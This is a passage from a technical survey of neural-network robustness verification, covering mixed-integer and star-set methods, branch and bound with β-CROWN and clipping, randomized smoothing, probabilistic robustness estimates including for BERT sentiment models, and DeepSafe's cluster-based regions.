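A second approach hands the cases to an existing optimiser. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a network by linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with sum z between l and u, output y, and a binary variable a, the inequalities are:

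y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

a = 0 or a = 1

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. Stable neurons need only a linear equation. The verifier adds the limits of the epsilon-ball and the condition that some rival label scores higher than the correct one, then uses the optimiser to search for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the network is robust on the ball.

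If a can take any value between 0 and 1, these inequalities become the triangle relaxation. In the example network, l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, so a = 1/2 allows an output of 0.2 when the sum is 0. This is the impossible value that loosened the linear bound at (0.3, 0.3). Optimisers solve this kind of relaxation first, then fix individual binary variables at 0 or 1 where the relaxed answer is not good enough.

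The limits l and u strongly affect the running time. Tjeng and colleagues compute them with interval arithmetic and use slower linear programming only for neurons that remain unstable. On one MNIST network, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced l and u with the symmetric limits −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds.

This method produced the first exact measurement of an MNIST classifier's robustness. At ε = 0.1, 4.38% of the test images had an adversarial example or were already misclassified, and the verifier proved the rest robust. A strong attack had found failures on 4.11% of the images, and the best earlier verifier had proved only that the failure rate was at most 5.82%.

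### Exact reachability with star sets

Reluplex and the mixed-integer method search for one bad input. Reachability analysis instead computes the set of all outputs that a region can produce. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, represent such sets as stars. A star contains every point of the form

c + α1v1 + … + αkvk,

where c is a centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which the only inequalities are −1 ≤ αi ≤ 1.

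A weighted sum changes the star's centre and directions but not its inequalities. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), this takes less computation than applying the same operation to a set described by its faces. At an unstable neuron, the star splits in two. One copy gains the inequality z ≥ 0 and is otherwise unchanged. The other gains z ≤ 0, and its coordinate for that neuron is set to zero.

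The example square is a star with coefficients e1 and e2, each from −1 to 1. The second neuron's sum is 0.2e1 − 0.2e2, so splitting on its sign adds the constraint e1 ≥ e2 to the first copy of the star and e1 ≤ e2 to the second. The margin is 0.5 + 0.4e2 in the first copy and 0.5 + 0.2e1 + 0.2e2 in the second, and solving a linear program for each confirms that the minimum is 0.1 in both.

The output stars use the same coefficients as the input region, so an exact analysis can trace any part of a star with a negative margin back to the inputs that produced it. It can therefore return the complete set of counterexamples, unlike a search that stops at the first one.

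*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that exact star analysis was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks. Exact analysis scales less well to images. Each unstable neuron can double the number of stars, and a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small block of pixels, can split a star once for every candidate in every block. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes the exact method as often infeasible for high-dimensional inputs or very large networks. NNV, a tool built around star sets, therefore tries approximate stars first and uses exact ones only if those fail.

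### Branch and bound

Most of the fastest current verifiers combine case splitting with the cheap bounds of the previous section. The general procedure is branch and bound:

1. Put the whole region on a list of open subproblems.
2. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower limit on the margin.
3. If the limit is above zero, the property holds on this subproblem. Discard it, and stop with a proof if the list is empty.
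4. Otherwise, search the subproblem for a counterexample, for instance by running an attack. If the search finds one, stop, because the property is false.
5. Choose an unstable neuron or an input dimension to split.
6. Add the two resulting subproblems to the list and return to step 2.

Splitting on neurons eventually ends because a network has a finite number of them and becomes linear once all are fixed. Splitting on inputs cuts the region into smaller boxes, where the bounds are tighter. It ends if the true minimum is nonzero, but may never end if the minimum is exactly zero.

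In the example network, splitting the second neuron into two cases settles the problem. The table gives the result of cutting the range of x1 into strips instead and recalculating the linear bound for each one.

| Range of x1 | Lower limit on m | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 | split at 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.033 | proved |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.033 | split at 0.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.02 | proved |
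| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.04 | proved |

The choice in step 5 can greatly change the size of the search. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the final bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching also computes actual bounds for the few best candidates before choosing.

### Putting split constraints into the bounds

A split makes one neuron linear and also excludes the inputs on the wrong side of it. Plain bound propagation takes advantage of the first effect but ignores the second. This did no harm in the example, where each case had a positive margin over the entire square. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give a small network in which the excluded inputs matter:

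z1 = x1 − 7x2 + 6

z2 = 5x1 − x2 − 7

f = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)

Here x1 ranges from −1 to 2 and x2 from −2 to 1, and the property is f ≥ 0. In the case z1 ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs zero, so the property holds only if z2 is never positive. Over the whole box, z2 reaches 5 at (2, −2), but z1 is 22 there, so that point is not in this case.

A linear program can impose z1 ≤ 0 directly, but linear programming solvers are slow and difficult to run on graphics processors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add a multiple of the constraint to the bound instead. Since z1 is never positive in this case, subtracting βz1 from z2 can't make the result smaller, for any β of zero or more. Therefore

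z2 ≤ z2 − βz1 = (5 − β)x1 + (7β − 1)x2 − 7 − 6β.

The largest value of the right-hand side over the box is 5 for β = 0, 1 for β = 1 and −3 for β = 5. With β = 5, the verifier shows that the second neuron is off throughout the case, so f = 0 and the property holds there. The opposite case contains the point (2, 1), where z1 = 1, z2 = 2 and f = −1, so the property is false on the box as a whole.

In a deep network, β-CROWN adds one such term for each split neuron during the backward substitution, with whichever sign keeps the limit valid. It tunes the multipliers β by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does with its slopes, and can stop at any point with a sound result. The multipliers also help rule out combinations of splits that no input satisfies. Larger multipliers can raise the lower limit for such a combination above zero, and the verifier then discards it. Plain bound propagation can miss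 these combinations, which makes the procedure incomplete without a separate check for them. On a common set of CIFAR-10 problems, Wang and colleagues' verifier was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

### Cutting planes and learned clauses

The calculation with β = 5 showed that in the small network, the second neuron is off whenever the first is off. In the binary variables of the mixed-integer encoding, this is a2 ≤ a1. Such an inequality is a cutting plane. Every actual input satisfies it, but some points that the relaxation allows do not, so adding it tightens the relaxation. A single cutting plane can tighten many subproblems and link neurons that the triangle relaxation treats separately.

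Verifiers obtain cutting planes from mixed-integer solvers or from subproblems they have already settled. Settled subproblems provide cuts because a verifier that has proved no counterexample has a certain combination of neurons on and off can write that fact as a linear inequality. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on one CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN verified 47.0% of images. Adding cuts from a mixed-integer solver raised this to 49.5%, and BICCOS, which infers cuts during branch and bound, reached 51.0%. The average time per verified image was 8.3 seconds for β-CROWN, 12.2 seconds with the solver's cuts, and 10.8 seconds for BICCOS.

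NeuralSAT takes the same idea from SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true. In the 2025 competition report, Kaulen and colleagues describe it as combining conflict-driven clause learning with a solver that checks feasibility using bounds. NeuralSAT treats "neuron 1 is on" and "neuron 2 is on" as true-or-false statements. After each choice, the solver looks for a contradiction with the network and the property. If it finds one, NeuralSAT works out which choices caused it and records a clause that forbids that combination.

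For the small network, such a clause could be "neuron 1 is on or neuron 2 is off". If another branch later turns neuron 2 on, the clause immediately forces neuron 1 on. Ordinary branch and bound might have to derive the same contradiction again in thousands of branches.

### Removing what is already settled

Clip-and-Verify targets work that branch and bound repeats. Suppose a bound fails to prove a subproblem as a whole. It may still prove most of it, but the usual procedure splits the entire subproblem anyway. For the example network at ε = 0.2, the linear bound was

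m ≥ 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.7.

The right-hand side is positive everywhere except near the corner (0.3, 0.3). The smallest box containing the unproved part has x1 between 0.3 and 0.5 and x2 between 0.3 and about 0.367, so its area is a twelfth of the original. Recalculating the linear bound on this box gives m ≥ 0.05, so the proof succeeds without splitting.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, and they also use it to cut away inputs that contradict a neuron split. In their small network, the constraint z1 ≤ 0 shrinks the box to x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 5/7 and 1. In this smaller box, z2 is at most about −2.7. Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each neuron's limits and gives the exact answer of −3, by the same calculation as with β = 5 above.

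The second method addresses a practical weakness of β-CROWN. Its multipliers can tighten the limits on every hidden neuron, but this is slow because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs. Implementations therefore usually compute those limits once, at the start, and reuse them in every subproblem, even after many splits have left them looser than necessary. For a network with three hidden layers, recomputing the limits in full can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while updating them for a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds.

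The table compares the α,β-CROWN verifier with and without clipping on two competition benchmarks, ACAS Xu and nn4sys (networks for tasks in computer systems). Times are totals for the instances each version verified.

| Version | ACAS Xu subproblems | ACAS Xu time (s) | nn4sys subproblems | nn4sys time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 7,154,387 | 281 | 4,440,252 | 1,581 |
| Relaxed clipping | 3,124,100 | 151 | 2,691,750 | 1,194 |
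| Complete clipping | 1,533,068 | 169 | 2,141,288 | 2,846 |

The number of subproblems alone is a poor guide to speed. On ACAS Xu, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 79% but the running time by only 40%, because each remaining subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the running time.

The ACAS Xu totals also depend heavily on a few instances. One accounts for 5.5 million of the 7.2 million subproblems in the first row, and complete clipping reduced that count to about 112,000. Another timed out without clipping and took 7 seconds with it. On the easier instances, the great majority, complete clipping was slightly slower, averaging 1.10 seconds compared with 1.03.

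### What determines the cost

The total number of neurons turns out to be a poor predictor of verification time. Tjeng and colleagues measured four MNIST networks at ε = 0.1:

| Network | ReLU neurons | Unstable, on average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
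| One hidden layer, certified training with another relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one takes almost 40 times as long to verify because its training left it with more unstable neurons. The smallest network is the slowest to verify. More than half of its neurons are unstable, and the initial bounds ruled out none of the nine wrong labels, compared with about seven for the large network.

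Radius and depth affect verification time largely by changing the number of unstable neurons. In a deep network, errors in the bounds also accumulate, which can make stable neurons in later layers appear unstable. Training can offset the effect of radius. Tjeng and colleagues verified small convolutional networks trained separately for radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the average times were 3.5, 7.3, 5.1 and 5.1 seconds. However, the networks' error on unaltered images rose from 1.9% to 26% as the radius increased.

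The number of inputs determines which kind of split is practical. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. ACAS Xu properties also tend to cover large regions, in which many neurons are unstable. Cutting one input range tightens the limits on all of those neurons at once. In an image, cutting the range of a single pixel barely changes any sum, but fixing one important neuron can improve the final limit considerably. The zonotope-based tool PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ones.

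Verification can still be slow when the network has few inputs. Zhou and colleagues tried to verify a property of a controller for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, a drone whose state is described by six numbers, over a large range of states. α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it succeeded in about 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems.

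### Time limits

In practice every experiment has a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it returns "unknown", just as an incomplete one does. The competition awards no points for a timeout.

With a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, Tjeng and colleagues found that the true error of the adversarially trained network in the table lies between 4.21% and 7.21%. The range is this wide because the verifier left 3% of the images undecided. For the network with 500 neurons, the range was 14.36% to 30.81%. An incomplete verifier designed for that network's training method proved robustness for 372 images on which the complete verifier had timed out. A complete verifier therefore does not necessarily prove more than an incomplete one in a given time.

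If the search is stopped early, the lowest bound among the open subproblems is still a valid lower bound on the margin over the whole region, and it is often much tighter than the initial bound. Wang and colleagues therefore stop their verifier early and use it as a strong incomplete verifier. A longer time limit can also settle more cases, whereas a fixed relaxation returns the same bound regardless of the time allowed. But when the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, even ten times as much time may cover only three or four more neurons.

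## Guarantees that hold with high probability

Exact verification becomes impractical for networks much smaller than those that full-resolution photographs require. Random sampling still works on the larger networks because it only requires running them. Researchers use sampling to obtain two different results, both called probabilistic. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from the network and guarantees, with high confidence, that no perturbation in a ball changes the new classifier's answer. Probabilistic local robustness measures the fraction of a ball that the original network labels correctly, so unlike smoothing, it does not protect against an adversary.

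### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an input x many times, runs the network f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise changes each pixel independently by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to such a copy.

Let pA be the probability of the most likely label, A, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns A for every input within an L2 distance of less than

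R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

Moving x a little moves the cloud of noisy copies a little, so the vote shares can't change abruptly. The proof works out the fastest possible change:

1. A perturbation of L2 length r shifts the whole cloud by r without changing its shape.
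2. The inputs that f labels A form some region, which contains a share pA of the original cloud. The proof assumes nothing else about the region, so it has to allow for the one that loses the largest share when the cloud shifts.
3. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation.
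4. Along the direction of the perturbation, the noise is a one-dimensional bell curve, and the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from its centre. The shift brings the centre closer to the boundary by r, so the share of A is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).
5. By the same argument, the share of any other label is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ).
6. A keeps winning as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ, which rearranges to r < R.

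The proof applies to networks of any size or design. R is also the largest radius that pA and pB alone can guarantee, because for a network with the flat boundary of step 3, the vote would change just beyond R.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to pick the candidate label, then count how many of 100,000 fresh copies receive it. They calculate a lower confidence bound on pA from this count, and the bound exceeds the true value with probability at most 0.001. They replace pB with its largest possible value, 1 − pA, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the lower bound is not above 0.5, the procedure abstains.

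If σ = 0.5 and the lower bound on pA is 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. Reaching that lower bound takes about 99,100 votes out of 100,000.

If the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 1.91. This is the largest radius any input can receive at this noise level and sample size, even if the network gives every possible image the same label. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 2.17. The limit is proportional to σ, but heavier noise makes the copies harder to classify.

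The error level of 0.001 is the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate, not the chance that a perturbation succeeds. If the bound on pA is correct, no perturbation shorter than R changes g's prediction. The error level applies to each certificate separately, so on average up to 50 of 50,000 certified images could have false certificates.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The original network may misclassify x itself or an input very close to it, so the vote has to be used in operation. The vote relies on a finite sample, and the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the leading label is not clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. The certificate rules out a wrong label within the certified radius, up to the sampling error, but an adversary can still cause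 an abstention with a perturbation just inside that radius that brings the vote close to even.

### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

Smoothing can certify a large radius only if the underlying network classifies noisy inputs accurately. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Neither model needed retraining. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trained a single network to both remove the noise and classify the image.

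The table compares their certified accuracy with that of LipNeXt, a deterministic method that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled to two billion parameters. Like SortNet, LipNeXt limits how far a perturbation can move the output, but it measures the perturbation in L2 distance. An L2 distance of 1 can move one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about 8 of their 255 steps each.

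| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 100,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 10,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 100,000 |
| Hu and colleagues (deterministic) | – | 22.4% | – | – | 1 |

Lei and colleagues report beating the diffusion method at every radius, but they compared their network with their own rerun of that method. The rerun used a less accurate classifier and reached 61.0% at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues' published figures are higher than Lei's at radii 0.5 and 1.0. The differences at the two larger radii are small enough to be due to chance, since Lei and colleagues tested 500 images and Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000.

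No single smoothed classifier achieves a whole row of the table, because each figure uses the noise level that worked best at that radius. Carlini's classifier for radius 0.5 labels 82.8% of unaltered images correctly, but the one for radius 2.0 labels only 60.0% correctly. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) therefore choose the noise level separately for each input. The original proof assumes the same noise at x and at the perturbed input, so an adversary must not be able to change the choice. To prevent this, they choose the noise level with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the probabilities of a false certificate add up. The method needs about 60% more computation, and they report ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier work at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

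Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 images at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. On newer hardware, the network in the table takes 1 minute 41 seconds per image. A smaller version with 10,000 copies takes 6 seconds and certifies 45.2% of images at radius 1.0, while one diffusion-based method takes 52 minutes. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies in the 2019 experiments. LipNeXt needs only one run and has no sampling error, but at radius 1.0 it certifies fewer than half as many images as the best smoothed classifiers.

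### Why smoothing suits L2 better than L-infinity

Most of the verifiers described so far work with L-infinity boxes, which smoothing handles poorly. A box of radius ε in n dimensions has corners at an L2 distance of ε√n from its centre, so a smoothing certificate covers the whole box only if R is greater than ε√n. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. An L2 radius of 1 therefore covers a box in which each value can change by about two thirds of one brightness step (1/255). Covering a box of radius 8/255 would require an L2 radius of about 12.

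A different kind of noise would not help much. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that noise that works for every possible network must overlap heavily with itself after any shift the adversary may make. A box allows shifts of length ε√n, so the variance of the noise on at least 99% of the pixels has to grow in proportion to n. Smoothing can therefore do little better than dividing the L2 radius by √n. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise that is independent from pixel to pixel.

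These results apply to methods that treat the network as a black box, so a method that used information about a particular network might avoid them. Higher resolution may also be less harmful than the formula suggests. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of an image tolerate more noise. Doubling the width and height quadruples n, but a classifier that averages each block of four pixels can then withstand twice the noise. The L2 radius and √n both double, so the L-infinity radius stays the same.

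### The fraction of a ball that is safe

Probabilistic local robustness is the probability that an input drawn at random from a ball, usually with every point equally likely, receives the same label as the centre. This probability can be 100% even when the network is not locally robust, because local robustness allows no exceptions. In the example network at ε = 0.25, the margin is zero along the bottom edge of the square, where x2 = 0.25, and positive everywhere else. The network is therefore not locally robust, but the probability is 100% because an edge has no area. At ε = 0.26, the network fails on about 1.9% of the square.

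In high dimensions the gap can be very large, because random changes to the pixels tend to cancel. Suppose a margin is the sum of 784 pixel values plus a constant, and equals 200ε at the centre of the box. The sum of independent, uniform random changes between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of about 16ε. The chance that they reduce the margin to zero is less than 1 in 10^33, but an adversary can do it by lowering every pixel by 0.26ε.

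Such a fraction can still be the right measure when nobody chooses the perturbation, as with random sensor noise, but the sampling distribution then has to resemble the real disturbance. Independent changes to each pixel are a poor model of dirt on a lens, which darkens many neighbouring pixels together, and a shared shift is what causes the failure in the example above. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that a failure rate in operation also depends on how often each input occurs.

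### Ways to estimate the fraction

**Plain sampling** runs the network on random inputs from the ball and counts the failures. If none of 100,000 inputs fails, the failing fraction is below 0.007% with 99.9% confidence, by the same calculation that limited the smoothing radius. Showing with the same confidence that the fraction is below one in a billion would take about 7 billion samples without a failure.

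**Rare-event simulation** reaches small probabilities in stages. It finds a margin that a tenth of random inputs fall below, samples only inputs below that margin, finds a lower margin that a tenth of those fall below, and repeats until the margin reaches zero. Twelve stages reach a probability of 10^−12. However, the later samples are not independent and can miss an isolated pocket of failures. Cohen and colleagues decided against Webb and colleagues' more efficient sampling technique (2019) because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees. Importance sampling, a related approach, draws more inputs from places where failures are likely and corrects for this with weights. Levy, Ashrov and Katz warn in *Towards Robust LLMs* (2025) that a few samples with very large weights can distort the resulting estimates.

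**Exact counting** divides the region into smaller and smaller parts until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the volume of each kind. Unlike an ordinary complete verifier, it can't stop at the first counterexample. The Exact Count algorithm is practical only for small networks. A related algorithm, CountingProVe, is faster but provides a statistical bound instead of an exact figure.

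**Conformal prediction** computes a bound that the next random sample will probably satisfy. Suppose a verifier draws 999 random inputs from a ball and sorts their margins. The next random input's margin is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it is at least the tenth-smallest of the 999 with probability 99% or more. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the new input must come from the same distribution as the others. In the 2025 competition report, Kaulen and colleagues describe a conformal method in the NNV tool that scales to larger networks than the tool's star sets do but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

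Park and colleagues use conformal prediction to speed up smoothing. They train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the original network's votes on noisy copies from the unaltered image alone. On separate calibration images, they measure how much the surrogate overestimates the winning share and subtract a large enough allowance from its later predictions. One run of the surrogate replaces up to 10,000 runs of the original network, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling. The computation saved exceeds that used in preparation after about 100,000 images.

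However, the resulting guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary smoothing, which limits the chance of a false certificate for each image separately. The surrogate's guarantee holds only on average over images from the same source as the calibration set, so its certificates could be wrong much more often for some kinds of image. It also doesn't cover an image that an adversary has selected or already altered.

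### Estimates for language models

Levy and colleagues apply sampling to language models using RoMA, a method its developers had tested on image classifiers. RoMA runs a classifier on random perturbed inputs and records the score of the runner-up label each time. It tests whether these scores follow a bell curve and, if they don't, applies a transformation that may make them fit. The fitted curve then gives the probability of a wrong answer. In principle, RoMA can estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but only if the curve is accurate in its tail, where there is little data to check it.

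They first compared RoMA with Exact Count on small networks. On the six that Exact Count finished, the two methods' results were within one percentage point of each other. Exact Count took between 211 and 3,696 seconds, and RoMA took about eight minutes each time. On five ACAS Xu networks, Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, while RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes and estimated that between 97.2% and 99.2% of inputs satisfied the property. The comparison provides little evidence of how accurate RoMA is when failures are rare, because the six networks failed on between 10.6% and 95% of inputs. At such rates, counting the failures among a few thousand samples would be about as accurate.

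The language models are two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the same BERT network, fine-tuned to label sentences as positive or negative. Each has 110 million parameters, far fewer than the billions that the paper itself associates with modern language models. The test set has 1,821 sentences, and the experiments use two kinds of perturbation:

- *Word substitutions* replace words at random positions with neighbours in Word2Vec, a system that represents words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. A replacement must have a similarity of at least 0.65 to the original word. Each sentence has up to 1,000 variants.
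- *Typing errors* replace one character with another letter of the alphabet.

| Perturbation | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitutions, sampled | 97.18% | 96.60% |
| Typing errors, sampled | 94.44% | 93.94% |
| Typing errors, all variants | 94.61% | 93.84% |

The figures are average shares of variants that the model still labels correctly. For word substitutions, the scores followed a bell curve for 81.60% of sentences with the best checkpoint and 75.07% with the final one, so the method's statistical assumption did not hold for roughly a fifth to a quarter of sentences. For typing errors, the scores failed the test even after the transformation. The sampled estimates were still close to the result of trying every variant. This shows that ordinary averaging worked well here, but it does not support the fitted curve.

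None of these figures shows how many sentences an adversary could get the model to misclassify. An average of 97% could mean that a few sentences fail often or that nearly every sentence has some failing variant. The exhaustive search over typing errors could have shown this for each sentence, but the paper gives only averages. Some apparent failures may be correct answers. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so Word2Vec can place them close together, and swapping them changes the sentiment the model is supposed to detect.

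### Types of guarantee compared

| Guarantee | What is certain | What is estimated | Over which inputs | For which model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic proof | No counterexample exists | Nothing | Every input in the region | The original network |
| Randomized smoothing | The radius, if the bound on pA is correct | pA, with a set error level for each input | Every input in an L2 ball | The smoothed classifier |
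| Smoothing with a surrogate | The radius, if the corrected prediction is not too high | The surrogate's error, averaged over images | An L2 ball around a random image from the calibration source | The smoothed classifier |
| Exact counting | The failing fraction | Nothing | The whole region, by volume | The original network |
| Sampling or rare-event simulation | Any failure found is a real counterexample | The failing fraction | Random inputs from a chosen distribution | The original network |
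| Conformal prediction within a ball | The minimum success rate, averaged over repeated calibrations | The limit on the margin | The next random input from the same distribution | The original network |

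## Regions drawn around clusters of similar inputs

All the guarantees described so far start with one input and a radius. A larger region would cover more of the inputs that a network will receive in use, but someone has to decide where the region ends. Requiring the same label for every two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in the input space, would force the network to give 3s and 8s the same label, because a chain of small steps connects any image of a 3 to any image of an 8.

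*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses labelled data to choose which regions to verify. It groups similar inputs that share a label, draws a ball around each group, and uses a verifier to check whether the network gives that label throughout the ball.

### How DeepSafe builds and checks a region

The method relies on k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means starts with k random centres and assigns each input to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It ignores labels, so one cluster can contain several. DeepSafe brings in the labels as follows:

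1. Run k-means with k equal to the number of labels.
2. Run it again inside every cluster with more than one label, setting k to the number of labels in that cluster. Repeat until every cluster has a single label.
3. Find the average of each cluster's inputs, its centroid. Set the radius r to the average distance of the inputs from the centroid. The maximum distance would reach into sparse border areas, where the right label is less certain.
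4. Rank the clusters by density, n/r, where n is the number of inputs, and keep the densest.
5. For each wrong label, search for an input within r of the centroid on which that label scores at least as high as the cluster's own label.

Suppose six inputs lie on a line, with label A at 0, 1 and 3 and label B at 4, 12 and 13. The first run of k-means produces {0, 1, 3, 4} and {12, 13}. The larger cluster has mixed labels, so a second run splits it into {0, 1} and {3, 4}, and a third splits {3, 4} into two single inputs. The input at 3 ends up alone even though {0, 1} has the same label, because k-means groups inputs only by distance. A cluster with one input has a radius of zero, so there is no region to check. On MNIST, 3,029 of the 60,000 training images ended up alone, and the rest formed 4,524 clusters with an average of about 13 images each.

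The method assumes that the true label of every input within r of the centroid is the cluster's label, a hypothesis Gopinath and colleagues state explicitly. If this is true, any other label the network assigns inside the region is an error. Otherwise, a supposed counterexample may be classified correctly, and a proof may certify a wrong label.

Ranking clusters by density is meant to select those for which the hypothesis is most plausible, but n/r is a crude measure of density. In five dimensions, doubling both n and r leaves n/r unchanged but multiplies the volume by 32, so the inputs are 16 times as sparse. Looking for overlaps between regions tests the hypothesis more directly. If two regions with different labels overlap, the hypothesis is false for at least one of them, and no network can pass the checks on both regions. Using the average distance as the radius makes overlaps less likely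 but does not rule them out.

Gopinath and colleagues used Reluplex for the checks, but any verifier would work. Small regions are easier to check because they have fewer unstable neurons. Checks for different clusters and labels can run in parallel. The method first tries the wrong label with the best score at the centroid, because that label is the most likely to produce a counterexample. Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists.

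### Targeted robustness

A region has targeted robustness against a label if the network never gives that label to an input in the region. If each wrong label is checked separately, a region can be useful even when the network is not fully robust on it. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a car whose network classifies traffic lights as red, yellow or green. Mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable, but the network must never mistake red for green. A region around images of red lights can be robust against "green" even if the network labels some of the images "yellow".

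The query in step 5 is stricter than this definition. Suppose that for an image of a red light, "red" scores 1, "green" scores 2 and "yellow" scores 3. The network outputs "yellow", so the image does not violate targeted robustness against "green", but the solver still returns it because "green" scores higher than "red". If the solver finds no such image, targeted robustness holds. If it finds one, this shows only that "red" is not the sole highest-scoring label for that image. To check targeted robustness exactly, the query would have to require "green" to score higher than every other label.

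### Results on ACAS Xu and MNIST

For one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, Gopinath and colleagues started with 2,662,704 labelled inputs. Clustering gave 146 clusters of one input and 7,100 larger clusters averaging 375 inputs each. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved safe against every wrong label | 18 |
| Proved safe against some labels, timed out on the rest | 9 |
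| Timed out without a result for any label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These add up to 36, and the preprint does not account for the other four clusters. In the abstract of the published version, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2018) report "many" safe regions but give no counts. The preprint also describes the network as having eight hidden layers of 300 neurons each, although ACAS Xu networks have six layers and 300 neurons in total.

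For the six clusters with counterexamples, the networks' developers advised that a valid counterexample should have the same intruder heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore repeated the search with these three inputs fixed, once at the centroid's values and once at the most common combination in the cluster. For two of the six clusters, Reluplex proved that these slices contained no counterexample. The two clusters are still not safe, because the original counterexamples exist elsewhere in them.

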